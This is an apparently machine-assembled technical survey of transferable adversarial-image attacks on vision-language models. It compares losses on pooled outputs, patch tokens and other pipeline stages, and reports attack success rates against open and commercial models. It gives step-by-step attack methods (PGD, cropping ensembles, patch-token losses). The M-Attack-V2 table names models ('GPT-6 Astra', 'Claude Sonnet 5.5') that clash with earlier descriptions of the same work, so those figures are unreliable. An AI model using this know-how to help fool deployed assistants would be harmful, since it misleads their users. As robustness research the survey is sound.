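# Which stage of a vision-language pipeline to attack for transferable adversarial images

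## The vision-language pipeline and the places a loss can be attached

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes a picture and a written prompt and answers in text. Captioning tools, assistants that accept photographs, and agents that work from screenshots all run on such models. Most have three parts. A vision encoder turns pixels into vectors, a projector converts those vectors into input for the language model, and the language model writes the answer.

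An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, usually by less than a viewer would notice, so that a model describes it wrongly. To find the alteration, the attacker needs a model they can run and differentiate, and a loss, which is a single number to minimize. The attacker can compute the loss at several places in a vision-language model: partway through the encoder, at the encoder's end, after the projector, inside the language model, or on the finished text. The choice matters most when the attacker computes the image on one model, the surrogate, and uses it against another, the victim. The alteration probably won't work on the victim unless it exploits something the two models share.

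### From pixels to text

LLaVA-1.5 is an open model that joins an image encoder, CLIP, to the language model Vicuna. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how it processes a photograph, x. Preprocessing crops x to a square and resizes it, and the encoder, a vision transformer, divides the result into 576 square patches. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) identifies the encoder as CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels. Each patch is 14 pixels on a side, so the resized image forms a grid of 24 by 24 patches (336 / 14 = 24).

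Each patch becomes a vector, called a patch token, and the tokens pass through B blocks. Each block first applies attention, which mixes into each token a weighted combination of the others, and then a feed-forward network, which transforms each token separately. Every block outputs one vector per patch, as the notation in *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) shows, so each token still corresponds to its patch at every depth, even though attention has mixed in information from elsewhere. Many encoders also carry a class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image. P(b) denotes the patch tokens after block b, and c(b) denotes the class token after block b.

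Image search and similar tasks need one vector for the whole picture. The encoder derives this vector, the pooled output g, from either the class token or a separate final pooling step.

The projector then maps encoder features to V, a sequence of visual tokens with the same width as the language model's word vectors. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) distinguishes projectors that keep one token per patch, such as the two-layer network in LLaVA, from those that compress the patches into a shorter sequence, such as the patch merger in the Qwen models. The language model receives V together with T, the word vectors of the prompt. It treats the visual tokens as more context, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that the language model's architecture needs no change to accept them. S(0) denotes the combined sequence, and S(j) denotes the hidden states after language-model layer j. The last layer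 yields probabilities for the next word, and repeated prediction produces the answer, y.

In one line, the route is

x → P(1), c(1) → … → P(B), c(B) → V → S(0) → S(1) → … → y

and g hangs off the encoder's end as a side branch.

### CLIP, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for captions. Its training loss is low when the image vector g is similar to the vector u of the matching caption and dissimilar to the vectors of the other captions in the batch. A final projection maps c(B), the class token after the last block, to g in the space that images and captions share.

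*GalLoP* (2024) attributes the low quality of CLIP's patch features after the last block to the fact that only the class token receives a training signal there. Inside the last block, B, the class token draws on the incoming patch tokens, P(B−1), so training shapes them. CLIP's loss does not depend on P(B), the patch tokens that block B outputs.

SigLIP differs from CLIP in its loss and its pooling. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) replaced CLIP's comparison across the whole batch with a separate yes-or-no decision for each pair of image and caption. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) describes the pooling, in which a learned query gathers the patch tokens through one additional attention layer after the last block. No class token runs through the blocks. For the successor model, *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025)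 used 256-pixel images and 16-pixel patches, which make 256 patches. They report a sequence length of 256, which leaves no room for an extra token.

So in SigLIP, g is a function of P(B), and training does reach the last patch tokens. For SigLIP 2, Tschannen and colleagues also attached a captioning decoder to the un-pooled features and, late in training, added a loss that makes the encoder predict the features of masked patches. An attacker who targets the last layer's patch tokens is therefore targeting vectors that several training losses shaped directly in SigLIP 2 but that training never used in CLIP.

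EVA-CLIP is a later family of CLIP-style models. *DeepInsert* (2025) describes its large g/14 version as a CLIP-based vision transformer. EVA-CLIP matters here mainly because BLIP-2 and several related models use it as their image encoder.

### What each victim reads

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the LLaVA paper, describes a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14, whose weights don't change during LLaVA's training, and a single matrix W as the projector. It compares patch features from before and after the encoder's last block. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the earlier features gave 90.92% accuracy and the later ones 89.96%. The paper hypothesizes that the last layer focuses more on global properties of the image, while the layer before it keeps more local detail. The gap is under one point on one benchmark, but it is consistent with GalLoP's account of how CLIP trains. In the notation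 above, the more accurate LLaVA computes V = W·P(B−1), so its answers don't depend on block B or g.

BLIP-2 puts a larger module, the Q-Former, between the encoder and the language model. In *BLIP-2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) tried two frozen encoders, CLIP ViT-L/14 and EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14, and removed the last block of each because the second-to-last gave slightly better results. The Q-Former is a small transformer with 188 million parameters and 32 learned query vectors. The queries attend to each other through self-attention and, in every other block, to the image features through cross-attention. The output, Q, is a set of 32 vectors of width 768, which a linear layer turns into V.

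Two details of this design matter for attacks. First, BLIP-2 receives the class token along with the patch tokens. Li and colleagues give the size of the ViT-L/14 features as 257 by 1024, and a 224-pixel image makes 256 patches, so the remaining vector is the class token. This token is c(B−1), one block before the one CLIP would have pooled, and it is only one of the 257 vectors. Second, Q has fewer than a tenth as many numbers as the features it draws on. Li and colleagues designed this bottleneck to keep what is relevant to text and discard the rest, so a disturbance in the patch tokens reaches the language model only if the queries pick it up.

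Newer models combine features from several encoder layers. *MolmoAct* (2025), a model for robots, joins each patch's features from the tenth-to-last layer and either the third-to-last or fourth-to-last, depending on the encoder. It then pools each two-by-two window of patches into one vector. *Molmo2* (2026) uses the third-to-last and ninth-to-last layers. Some designs also use much earlier layers. *Connector-S* (2025), a survey of projectors, lists MMFuser, which uses layer 23 to query features from layers 3, 8, 13 and 18.

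According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model's encoder starts from SigLIP 2, and a merger compresses each two-by-two group of patch features into one visual token. Separate mergers take features from three levels of the encoder and add them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. An attack on an intermediate encoder block therefore disturbs features that Qwen3-VL's language model receives directly, whereas LLaVA's receives them only after the remaining encoder blocks have processed them.

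A language model can receive a feature without relying on it, however. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which features models rely on by feeding the entries contradictory pictures. They took 64 photographs, recolored one object at a time from red to blue, and gave the recolored version either to the main entry at the language model's input, which carries the final encoder features, or to the later entries, which carry the intermediate ones. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, recoloring the picture at the main entry changed 65 to 74% of the answers about the object, while recoloring it at the later entries changed none. In Granite Vision, an IBM model whose later entries carry a mixture of intermediate-layer and other features, the later entries had slightly more influence than the main one.

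The intermediate features in Qwen3-VL can affect its answers, though. When Du and colleagues mildly blurred the main entry's picture, conflicting stripes at the later entries switched 81% of the 32B model's answers, against 20% with a sharp picture. This is only loose evidence about attacks, because an adversarial perturbation disturbs all the entries together and the stripes were not designed to fool an encoder. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a model with intermediate inputs must be easy to fool with intermediate-level attacks.

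None of these victim models uses g, the pooled output, which is meant for search and classification and isn't needed for chat. LLaVA and BLIP-2 stop before the block that would produce it, and the Molmo and Qwen models pass on grids of patch features instead.

A loss on g can still be useful, because its gradient runs back through the patch tokens, so an optimizer that changes g changes them too. But g is a weighted summary, and many different sets of patch tokens have nearly the same summary. Suppose the pooling attention in some image rests almost entirely on ten patches. The optimizer can then bring g to its target by changing those ten tokens and whatever feeds them, while LLaVA's language model receives all 576 tokens, most of which still describe the original scene.

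### The attack as constrained optimization

Let δ be the change to the pixels. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

minimize L(x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

where L is the loss at the chosen stage and ε is the perturbation budget. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

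The standard solver is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It runs the surrogate forward as far as the chosen stage, computes L, and propagates the gradient back to the pixels. It then keeps only the sign of the gradient and shifts each pixel value by a small fixed step α in the direction that lowers L:

δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

The clipping is the projection in the method's name, and it moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. A second clip keeps the pixel values valid, and then the loop repeats. Taking the sign of the gradient suits this kind of budget because the limit applies to each pixel value separately, so a pixel with a small gradient can change as much as one with a large gradient. In *SGHA-Attack*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran 100 of these steps at 8/255 on open models, and added a stronger setting of 300 steps at 16/255 for commercial models.

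Most losses on features measure cosine distance,

D(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 0 when two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. It ignores their lengths. Some attacks use the mean squared error instead, which does take length into account.

A targeted attack moves the features of x + δ toward those of other content. For a loss on the pooled output, the target can be u, the caption vector of a target sentence, or g of a target picture. For a loss on the encoder's intermediate layers, a target picture is the natural choice because intermediate image features have no ready-made counterpart in text. An untargeted attack moves the features away from those of x, with L = −D(features of x + δ, features of x).

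In the untargeted version, PGD would never move if it started from the unmodified image. At δ = 0 the two sets of features are identical, so the distance between them is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, started instead from a copy of the image with a trace of random noise, which makes the initial gradient nonzero.

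The stage also affects how much compute the attack needs. A loss on the output text requires forward and backward passes through the whole pipeline at every step, while a loss inside the encoder skips the language model. In the four open models that Zini and colleagues attacked, the encoder accounts for between 1.6% and 18% of all parameters. The share falls to 0.9% in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which has the same encoder as one of the four.

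### Surrogates, victims and scores

An adversarial image transfers if it succeeds against a victim model that was not used to compute it. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for transfer when the attack uses only an encoder as surrogate. First, the perturbation must also change the features of the victim's encoder, which may differ from the surrogate in patch size and training data. Second, that change must persist through the projector and the language model and alter the output text.

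A gray-box attacker, who has the victim's encoder but not the rest of the model, automatically meets the first condition. Zini and colleagues worked in this setting but call it white-box because the attacker has full access to the encoder, although their optimization doesn't involve the projector or the language model. The setting is realistic when developers freeze a public encoder, as LLaVA's and BLIP-2's did, because anyone can download the weights the victim uses. Qwen3-VL's developers instead trained the encoder together with the rest of the model on trillions of tokens, so the public SigLIP 2 is related to the encoder inside the model but no longer identical to it. An attacker who wants the exact encoder has to take it from the Qwen release.

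Zhang and colleagues assume the opposite extreme, a zero-query black box. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's architecture or weights, never sends it a trial image, and computes everything on a public model such as CLIP. Outsiders attacking commercial systems are in roughly this position. Among the victims Wang and colleagues list, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use the same EVA-CLIP encoder and two LLaVA models use versions of CLIP ViT-L/14, while the encoders of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 are undisclosed.

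The second condition is not guaranteed, even within one model family. Zhang and colleagues ranked image patches by the attention they receive in CLIP ViT-L/14 and in LLaVA, and compared the top fifth of each list. The average intersection over union was 0.11, the same as for two random selections of that size. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but a perturbation concentrated on the patches CLIP attends to most may well miss the ones LLaVA's answer depends on.

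One of the two main ways researchers score the outcome is the CLIP score, which is the similarity between the victim's answer and the target sentence after a CLIP text encoder has turned both into vectors. Researchers often average it over several text encoders. The score is continuous and takes little compute, but it can be well above zero without any attack. In tests by Wang and colleagues, unaltered images already scored 0.45 on BLIP-2 and 0.29 on LLaVA-NeXT against unrelated target sentences. An attack that scored 0.45 would therefore have failed completely on BLIP-2 but moved LLaVA-NeXT's answers closer to the target, so comparisons across victims should include the scores for unaltered images.

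Alternatively, a second language model can judge whether two descriptions describe the same thing. The attack success rate (ASR) is then the share of images on which the attack meets its criterion. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and reported separate rates for fooling the victim at all (untargeted) and for reaching the target (targeted). Zini and colleagues used a small Granite model that compares one-sentence descriptions. In their gray-box tests, every untargeted rate was at least 93% and no targeted rate reached 50%. Because targeted success is so much harder, an ASR is difficult to interpret unless it is labeled as targeted or untargeted.

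### The stages side by side

| Stage of the loss | What the loss compares | What the gradient passes through | What a victim is likely to share (inferred from published architectures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate encoder block | P(b), c(b) or both, at one or more depths b | Encoder blocks 1 to b | The identical blocks if it froze the same public encoder; otherwise at most similar features. Qwen3-VL and the MMFuser design also feed such features to the language model |
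| Late patch tokens | P(B−1) or P(B), one vector per patch | All or nearly all encoder blocks | The role of these vectors: most victims build V from late patch tokens. The exact layer varies |
| Pooled output | g, one vector for the image | All encoder blocks and the pooling step | The training goal of matching images to captions, if its encoder is of the CLIP or SigLIP kind. The victim usually discards g itself |
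| Projector or Q-Former | V or Q | Encoder (up to the layer the projector reads) and projector | Little outside a model's own family, since developers usually train the projector for one pairing of encoder and language model |
| Language-model hidden states | S(j), which also depends on the prompt | Encoder, projector and the first j language-model layers | Something only if it builds on the same or a closely related language model |
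| Output text | Probability of chosen words in y | The whole surrogate | No particular module; at most similar behavior from similar training data |

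## Matching the encoder's pooled output

A loss on the pooled output compares just two vectors. The attacker encodes a target picture, x_t, encodes the altered image x + δ at every step, and minimizes the cosine distance between the results:

L(x + δ) = 1 − cos(g(x + δ), g(x_t))

### AttackVLM

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used this loss in an attack now known as AttackVLM. The attack uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn a target sentence into a picture, which serves as x_t. Targeting the picture transferred better than targeting the sentence's own vector, u, on all six victims tested. The attack's 100 PGD steps at 8/255 took less than a second per image on one GPU.

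The attack nearly achieves its goal on the surrogate, CLIP ViT-B/32. It raised the photographs' average similarity to the target sentence from 0.142 to 0.302, close to the 0.313 average for pictures that Stable Diffusion made to illustrate the sentence.

Transfer varied much more between models. The CLIP score of the victim's answer rose from 0.450 to 0.755 on BLIP, an older captioning model, and from 0.452 to 0.543 on BLIP-2. On LLaVA it barely changed, from 0.388 to 0.400, even though LLaVA's encoder also belongs to the CLIP family. Zhao and colleagues drew their surrogates from both CLIP and BLIP, so the large gain on BLIP may be partly because a surrogate was very similar to the victim.

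When the attack could also send trial images to LLaVA and adjust to its answers, the score on LLaVA rose to 0.542 at the same perturbation budget of 8/255. Images that move LLaVA toward the target therefore exist within that budget, but matching g on a surrogate mostly fails to find them.

### What equal pooled vectors leave free

A small example shows how two images can agree in g and differ everywhere else. Take an encoder that simply averages its patch tokens, and an image with two patches whose tokens hold three numbers each. The target picture's tokens are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with mean (0.5, 0.5, 0). The adversarial image's tokens are (0.5, 0.5, 5) and (0.5, 0.5, −5). The third coordinates cancel, the mean is again (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the loss is exactly 0. Yet for either adversarial token and either target token,

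cos = 0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.5² + 5²) ≈ 0.10

so every pair is close to a right angle. LLaVA's projector transforms each token separately, so a model of that kind would pass on two tokens that resemble nothing in the target picture.

The gap grows with the number of patches. An encoder with 576 tokens of width 1,024 outputs 589,824 numbers, but matching their mean imposes only 1,024 constraints. The attacker can only change pixels, within a tight budget, and the encoder's weights limit which token values those pixels can produce, so the fives in the example are an exaggeration. Still, for a given mean, the loss is the same whether or not the individual tokens match.

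CLIP instead pools through its class token. In each block, attention adds to this token a weighted sum of vectors computed from the patch tokens, with weights that depend on the image. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, third coordinates of 5 and −5 no longer cancel, but 5 and −7.5 do. The optimizer can also change the weights to draw attention to a few helpful patches. A loss on CLIP's g places no constraint on P(B), and neither does CLIP's training.

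In SigLIP, a loss on g constrains P(B), but only through one vector that summarizes a few hundred patches. Differences in individual patches can still cancel out, and attention can still shift between patches.

### M-Attack: random crops and several surrogates

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, kept the cosine similarity between pooled vectors as the objective but changed the encoder's input. At each step, their method, M-Attack, takes a random crop covering between half and all of the adversarial image, enlarges it to full size, and matches its pooled vector to that of the target image or a random crop of the target. M-Attack averages the cosine similarity over three CLIP encoders: ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and a ViT-g/14 trained on LAION. The standard run uses 300 steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255.

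Cropping limits the cancellation between tokens in the example above. If a crop contains only the first adversarial token, the mean becomes (0.5, 0.5, 5), its cosine with the target mean is 0.14, and the loss rises from 0 to 0.86. A perturbation has to keep the loss low across many overlapping crops, each with its own pooled vector. Some tokens can still cancel, for instance those from neighboring patches that nearly always fall into the same crop. But cropping and enlarging also shift the patch boundaries, so the tokens change from crop to crop.

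A comparison of matching schemes in the M-Attack paper supports this reading. Matching the whole adversarial image to the whole target gave the highest similarity between the two pooled vectors, and so the best loss, but the lowest success rate on the victim models. Li and colleagues also found that cropping the adversarial image was essential, while cropping the target hardly mattered. Rotations and shifts, which also change the part of the image in view, worked fairly well in place of crops, but color changes did not. Removing the ensemble of surrogates reduced the attack's performance by about 40%.

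On 100 images, M-Attack reached an attack success rate of 95% on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5. AttackVLM, at the same budget but with a single surrogate, never exceeded 2%. These rates use a fairly lenient criterion, under which an attack succeeds if a language model rates the similarity between the victim's descriptions of the adversarial image and the target picture above 0.3. Under a stricter criterion, which requires the description to match every keyword that people had assigned to the target picture, M-Attack succeeded on 13% of images on GPT-4o. The attack therefore usually brought GPT-4o's description close to the target's subject but seldom reproduced the whole scene.

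### M-Attack-V2: averaging over crops

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, the same group (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness in the crops. They measured how well the gradients of two crops agree on the pixels they share. With the target fixed, the cosine between the gradients was below 0.1 when the crops' intersection over union was under 0.8. In M-Attack itself, where the source and target crops both change at every step, the cosine was close to zero, so each step pushed the pixels in a direction nearly unrelated to the last.

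They trace this to the fixed patch grid. Moving a crop by a few pixels changes which pixels each token covers. This changes the attention weights, and therefore the gradient for every token. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with no such grid, kept a consistent gradient pattern when crops overlapped heavily. Cropping the target causes a separate problem because it changes the vector the attack is meant to match.

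M-Attack-V2 makes four changes. It averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. It transforms the target mildly instead of cropping it aggressively, and adds two similar images as extra targets with a lower weight. It carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps. It also uses four CLIP encoders, chosen for their varied patch sizes and training data.

A bound in the paper shows what the averaging can do. If single-crop gradients have variance σ² and their deviations from the mean gradient have an average correlation of ρ, the average over K crops has variance of at most

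σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

With ten crops and no correlation, the variance falls to a tenth of its original value. With a correlation of 0.2, it falls only to 0.28, and more crops could not bring it below 0.2. In practice, the agreement between successive gradients rose from near zero to about 0.2.

The last two rows of the table give success rates from the M-Attack-V2 paper, with 100 image pairs and a budget of 16/255.

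| | AttackVLM | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors the loss compares | Pooled outputs | Pooled outputs | Pooled outputs |
| Surrogates | One encoder | Three CLIP encoders | Four CLIP encoders |
| View of the adversarial image at each step | Whole image | One random crop | Ten random crops |
| Target | One whole picture | One picture, whole or cropped | One picture and two similar ones, mildly transformed |
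| ASR on GPT-6 Astra | 0–2% | 40% | 60% |
| ASR on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1–2% | 85% | 97% |

With 100 pairs, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points. The full method scored 68% on GPT-6 Astra in the paper's test of the components but 60% in the main comparison, and other groups that re-ran M-Attack reported conflicting rates. The 20-point gain over M-Attack is still large enough to take seriously. In the test of the components, going back to a single crop lowered the rate by 11 points on GPT-6 Astra and 14 on GPT-6 Luna. Removing the momentum lowered it by 12 points on Luna but raised it by 2 on Astra, so its value is less certain.

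Zhao and colleagues report that M-Attack-V2 does better after 100 steps than M-Attack after 500, but those 100 steps take more compute. M-Attack-V2 runs ten crops through four encoders, which takes 40 gradient computations per step, or 4,000 in 100 steps. M-Attack uses three encoders and needs 1,500 for its 500 steps. M-Attack-V2 is therefore far more efficient per step, but the comparison doesn't show that it does better with the same compute.

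The choice of surrogates also mattered. When the group added two models to the four encoders, the rate on GPT-6 Astra rose from 60% to 73%. The added models were InternVL3-1B, a small vision-language model, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions.

### Transfer across encoders and into the full model

Zhang and colleagues studied why perturbations computed on one encoder fail on complete models that use a different encoder. For each image, prompt and correct answer, they define transfer from surrogate encoder S to victim V as 1 if V answers incorrectly when shown the adversarial image and 0 if it still answers correctly. This criterion is untargeted, so the rates below aren't comparable with M-Attack's.

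One of the three causes of failure they identify is that models attend to different parts of an image. The top fifth of patches in CLIP ViT-L/14 overlapped with LLaVA's by 0.11, which is chance level, and with SigLIP's by 0.16, which is only slightly above it. Grad-ECLIP uses the gradient of CLIP's pooled similarity to score each patch by its contribution to the similarity between the image and its caption. Its map overlapped with LLaVA's by 0.22, which is still low but twice the chance level, so the pooled output carries some information about which patches other models use.

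Another cause is that many patches hardly matter to the answer. Masking random patches removed fewer of a caption's keywords than masking the same number of patches that Grad-ECLIP ranked highest. The last cause is that existing attacks miss many of the important patches. VT-Attack, an earlier method, disturbed only 41% of the patches in Grad-ECLIP's top fifth. Its loss covers individual patch tokens as well as global features, so this problem is not limited to attacks with pooled losses.

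For the main experiments, the group computed perturbations on CLIP ViT-L/14 at 8/255 and used each victim model to write one-sentence captions for 1,000 photographs. A judge model then checked whether each caption still fit the original photograph. An attack by Cui and colleagues comes closest to a pure pooled loss. It lowers the similarity between the image's vector and its caption's vector. The group's own Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA) combines pooled and patch-token losses and concentrates the perturbation where Grad-ECLIP scores are high.

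| Victim | Victim's encoder | Cui and colleagues | VT-Attack | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 41.8% | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 26.8% | 27.6% | 38.6% |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 24.6% | 31.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Its own vision transformer | 24.2% | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 21.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

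Both conditions for transfer, reaching the victim's encoder and surviving the rest of the model, are visible in these results. The success rates are lower on every victim whose encoder differs from the surrogate. With LLaVA as the victim, replacing the matching surrogate with SigLIP cut the success rate of Cui and colleagues' attack from 41.8% to 19.8%, and using DINOv2 cut it to 16.0%. But even with the matching surrogate, more than half of LLaVA's captions remained acceptable. A perturbation can evidently change CLIP's pooled output as intended and still leave LLaVA enough intact patch tokens to describe the scene. OpenFlamingo's near-total failure is weaker evidence because that model is fragile in general. It misclassified 54% of unaltered images in a ten-category test, compared with 7% for LLaVA.

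Zhang and colleagues suggest that attacks on the class token suit vision-language models poorly because those models depend on patch-level detail. Their evidence comes from three image-classification techniques that change how the gradient passes through a vision transformer. With these techniques added, Cui and colleagues' attack reached between 17.6% and 35.6% on LLaVA, less than it achieved without them. The explanation is consistent with the input to LLaVA's projector, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the unmodified attack also works through the pooled output and did better. The result shows only that these gradient changes didn't help in this case.

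GDA's lead also needs a qualification, because its budget of 8/255 is an average over the image, while the other attacks had to stay within 8/255 at every pixel. By default, GDA gives every pixel a limit of 1.6/255 and distributes the rest of the budget in proportion to the pixels' Grad-ECLIP scores, so a pixel with twice the average score may change by up to 14.4/255. This reallocation accounts for 6.6 points of GDA's rate on LLaVA and 7.8 on Qwen2.5-VL.

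The choice of surrogates and input transformations had a much larger effect on commercial victims. With a single surrogate, GDA reached at most 20% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, even at 16/255. With three CLIP surrogates and random input transformations, it reached 80.0% on GPT-4o, and Cui and colleagues' simpler loss reached 52.0% under the same conditions. M-Attack gained from similar changes in the targeted setting. Two attacks with the same loss at the same stage can therefore differ more than two attacks at different stages, so a low rate for plain AttackVLM is weak evidence of what the pooled stage can achieve.

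### Why later attacks keep the pooled term

The pooled output takes little compute to use, and every contrastive encoder produces it. These practical advantages partly make up for what it leaves unconstrained.

Matching the pooled output also makes ensembles simple. For a 224-pixel image, ViT-B/32 produces 49 patch tokens, ViT-B/16 produces 196 and ViT-g/14 produces 256. A patch-level loss needs a separate comparison for each grid, whereas a pooled loss gives one cosine per encoder, and these can be averaged directly. The target picture also doesn't need the same layout as the photograph. If the target has a dog on the left and the photograph has a tree there, a loss that compares patches by position pushes the tree's patches to match the dog's. With a pooled loss, the optimizer can add the dog wherever it is easiest. Random cropping depends on this tolerance for different layouts, because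 it moves everything in the picture to a new position.

For these reasons, later methods tend to add to the pooled loss instead of replacing it. FOA-Attack, for example, matches patch tokens as well as the class token. The GDA experiments give a rough estimate of the pooled term's contribution. A loss on the distance between all the encoder's tokens before and after the perturbation reached 39.0% on LLaVA and 25.0% on Qwen2.5-VL. Adding the pooled similarity between image and caption raised these rates to 44.2% and 30.0%. Adding a loss on the patch tokens for each noun in the caption raised them further, to 48.8% and 31.2%. This second gain was about as large as the first on LLaVA but much smaller on Qwen2.5-VL.

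## Matching patch tokens in the last encoder layer

LLaVA and similar models pass patch tokens to the language model, and a loss on the pooled embedding leaves those tokens largely unconstrained. An attacker can instead compute the loss on the patch tokens themselves. In an untargeted attack, the optimizer pushes each patch token of the altered image away from the token for the same patch of the original. A targeted attack is harder to set up because nothing determines which patch of the original image should resemble which patch of the target image.

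### VT-Attack: three losses and their separate effects

In *Break the Visual Perception*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested three untargeted losses separately and then added them to form VT-Attack. The feature loss measures how far each patch token has moved from its clean value. The relation loss groups the clean tokens with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of k centers, and then pushes each altered token away from the center of its original group. This is meant to affect tokens that would otherwise move without changing their meaning. For example, a patch of fur may move far from its clean value and still resemble the fur next to it. The semantics loss, a pooled loss, lowers the similarity between the class token and the vector of the image's caption.

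The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images, 1,000 PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. All are gray-box, since every victim model uses the same encoder the attack ran on. The scores below are CLIP similarities, multiplied by 100, between the original image and the victim's caption for the altered one. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Victim | Unaltered image | Semantics only | Feature only | Relation only | VT-Attack |
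|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 31.94 | 22.81 | 20.83 | 20.58 | 20.33 |
| Otter | 30.87 | 19.26 | 18.58 | 17.78 | 16.76 |
| OpenFlamingo | 31.95 | 19.10 | 17.98 | 17.84 | 17.48 |
| BLIP-2 | 30.44 | 21.14 | 21.01 | 20.76 | 20.32 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.45 | 21.50 | 21.11 | 21.09 | 20.64 |
| InstructBLIP | 31.07 | 20.52 | 20.45 | 20.82 | 20.47 |

The patch-token losses nearly always did better than the semantics loss, but the margin varied with the victim model. On LLaVA, Otter and OpenFlamingo, which use CLIP, the better of the two patch losses led by 1.3 to 2.2 points. On the three models with EVA-CLIP and a Q-Former, it led by at most 0.4 points. The Q-Former may explain the smaller margin, since it also receives the class token and compresses all its input. But the encoders differ too, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

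The difference between the losses is also much smaller when measured on captions. Wang and colleagues had people check Otter's answers to 30 prompts. When the prompt asked for a short caption, the semantics loss succeeded 86.0% of the time and the feature loss 88.4%. On specific questions, such as whether the picture contains a mobile phone, the semantics loss succeeded only 31.5% of the time, against 69.8% for the feature loss and 71.1% for the relation loss. The semantics loss, which targets the pooled embedding, evidently left enough information in the patch tokens for Otter to answer many of these questions correctly.

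The success rate of the patch losses fell as the number of segments in the image grew, while that of the semantics loss stayed roughly level. Wang and colleagues suggest that a complex image can still have a simple caption, and give this as a reason for keeping all three loss terms.

Pushing tokens away from their clean values moves them in no particular direction. Different victim models gave unrelated descriptions of the same altered image, and LLaVA sometimes produced only strings of repeated words. It even failed on questions that didn't concern the image, such as what artificial intelligence is. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is LLaVA's small linear projector, which passes corrupted tokens straight to the language model. An untargeted success rate counts such gibberish as a success, although a user would notice it at once.

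None of these tests involves an unfamiliar encoder. The earlier comparison by Zhang and colleagues included four victim models with unfamiliar encoders, and VT-Attack beat the pooled attack on all four, by at most 7.2 points.

### VEAttack and the theoretical case for patch tokens

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the attack to one term, which lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and altered patch tokens. The attack needs no captions or text encoder. The paper supports the choice of patch tokens with two propositions.

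The first concerns a projector that consists of a single matrix W. If the patch tokens change by ΔP, the visual tokens change by ΔV = ΔP·W, and

‖ΔV‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖ΔP‖

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and σ_min(W), the smallest singular value of W, is the smallest factor by which the matrix can scale a change in any direction. LLaVA's projector maps 1,024 numbers to 4,096, so it can preserve every direction. Mei and colleagues measured a σ_min of about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. By this bound, a change of size 10 in the patch tokens would have a size of at least 5.97 after projection.

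The guarantee is for a single matrix, so it doesn't directly apply to LLaVA-1.5's two-layer projector. BLIP-2's Q-Former compresses its input, so some changes to the patch tokens can be lost entirely. The guarantee holds for any change in the patch tokens, including one produced by a pooled loss, so it gives no reason to choose between a patch-token loss and a pooled one. It also doesn't establish that the language model's answer will change.

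The second proposition makes the actual comparison. Suppose an attack on the class token changes it by an amount Δ. Mei and colleagues derive that the patch tokens, N in number, then change by at most about

(3 / √N) · Δ

With N = 256 this is 0.19Δ, and with LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches it is 0.125Δ. The derivation follows one attention layer backward and forward, on the assumption that every token attends about equally to all N + 1 tokens:

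1. The gradient of the class token reaches the layer's incoming class token at nearly full strength, because a residual connection carries each token past the attention step. It reaches each incoming patch token with a weight of only about 1/(N + 1).
2. A step along this gradient changes the incoming class token by about Δ and each patch token by about Δ/(N + 1).
3. On the way forward, each patch token picks up three changes of about Δ/(N + 1): one from the class token, one from the other patches together, and its own.
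4. Over N patches, changes of 3Δ/(N + 1) combine to √N · 3Δ/(N + 1), or roughly 3Δ/√N.

The constant 3 comes from assuming that the layer's value matrix, which transforms tokens before attention mixes them, has a norm of 1. Mei and colleagues measured 1.23 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which raises the constant to about 4 and hardly affects the conclusion. The assumption of equal attention matters more. If the class token attends mainly to a few patches, the gradient on those patches is many times larger than 1/(N + 1), and the bound no longer holds.

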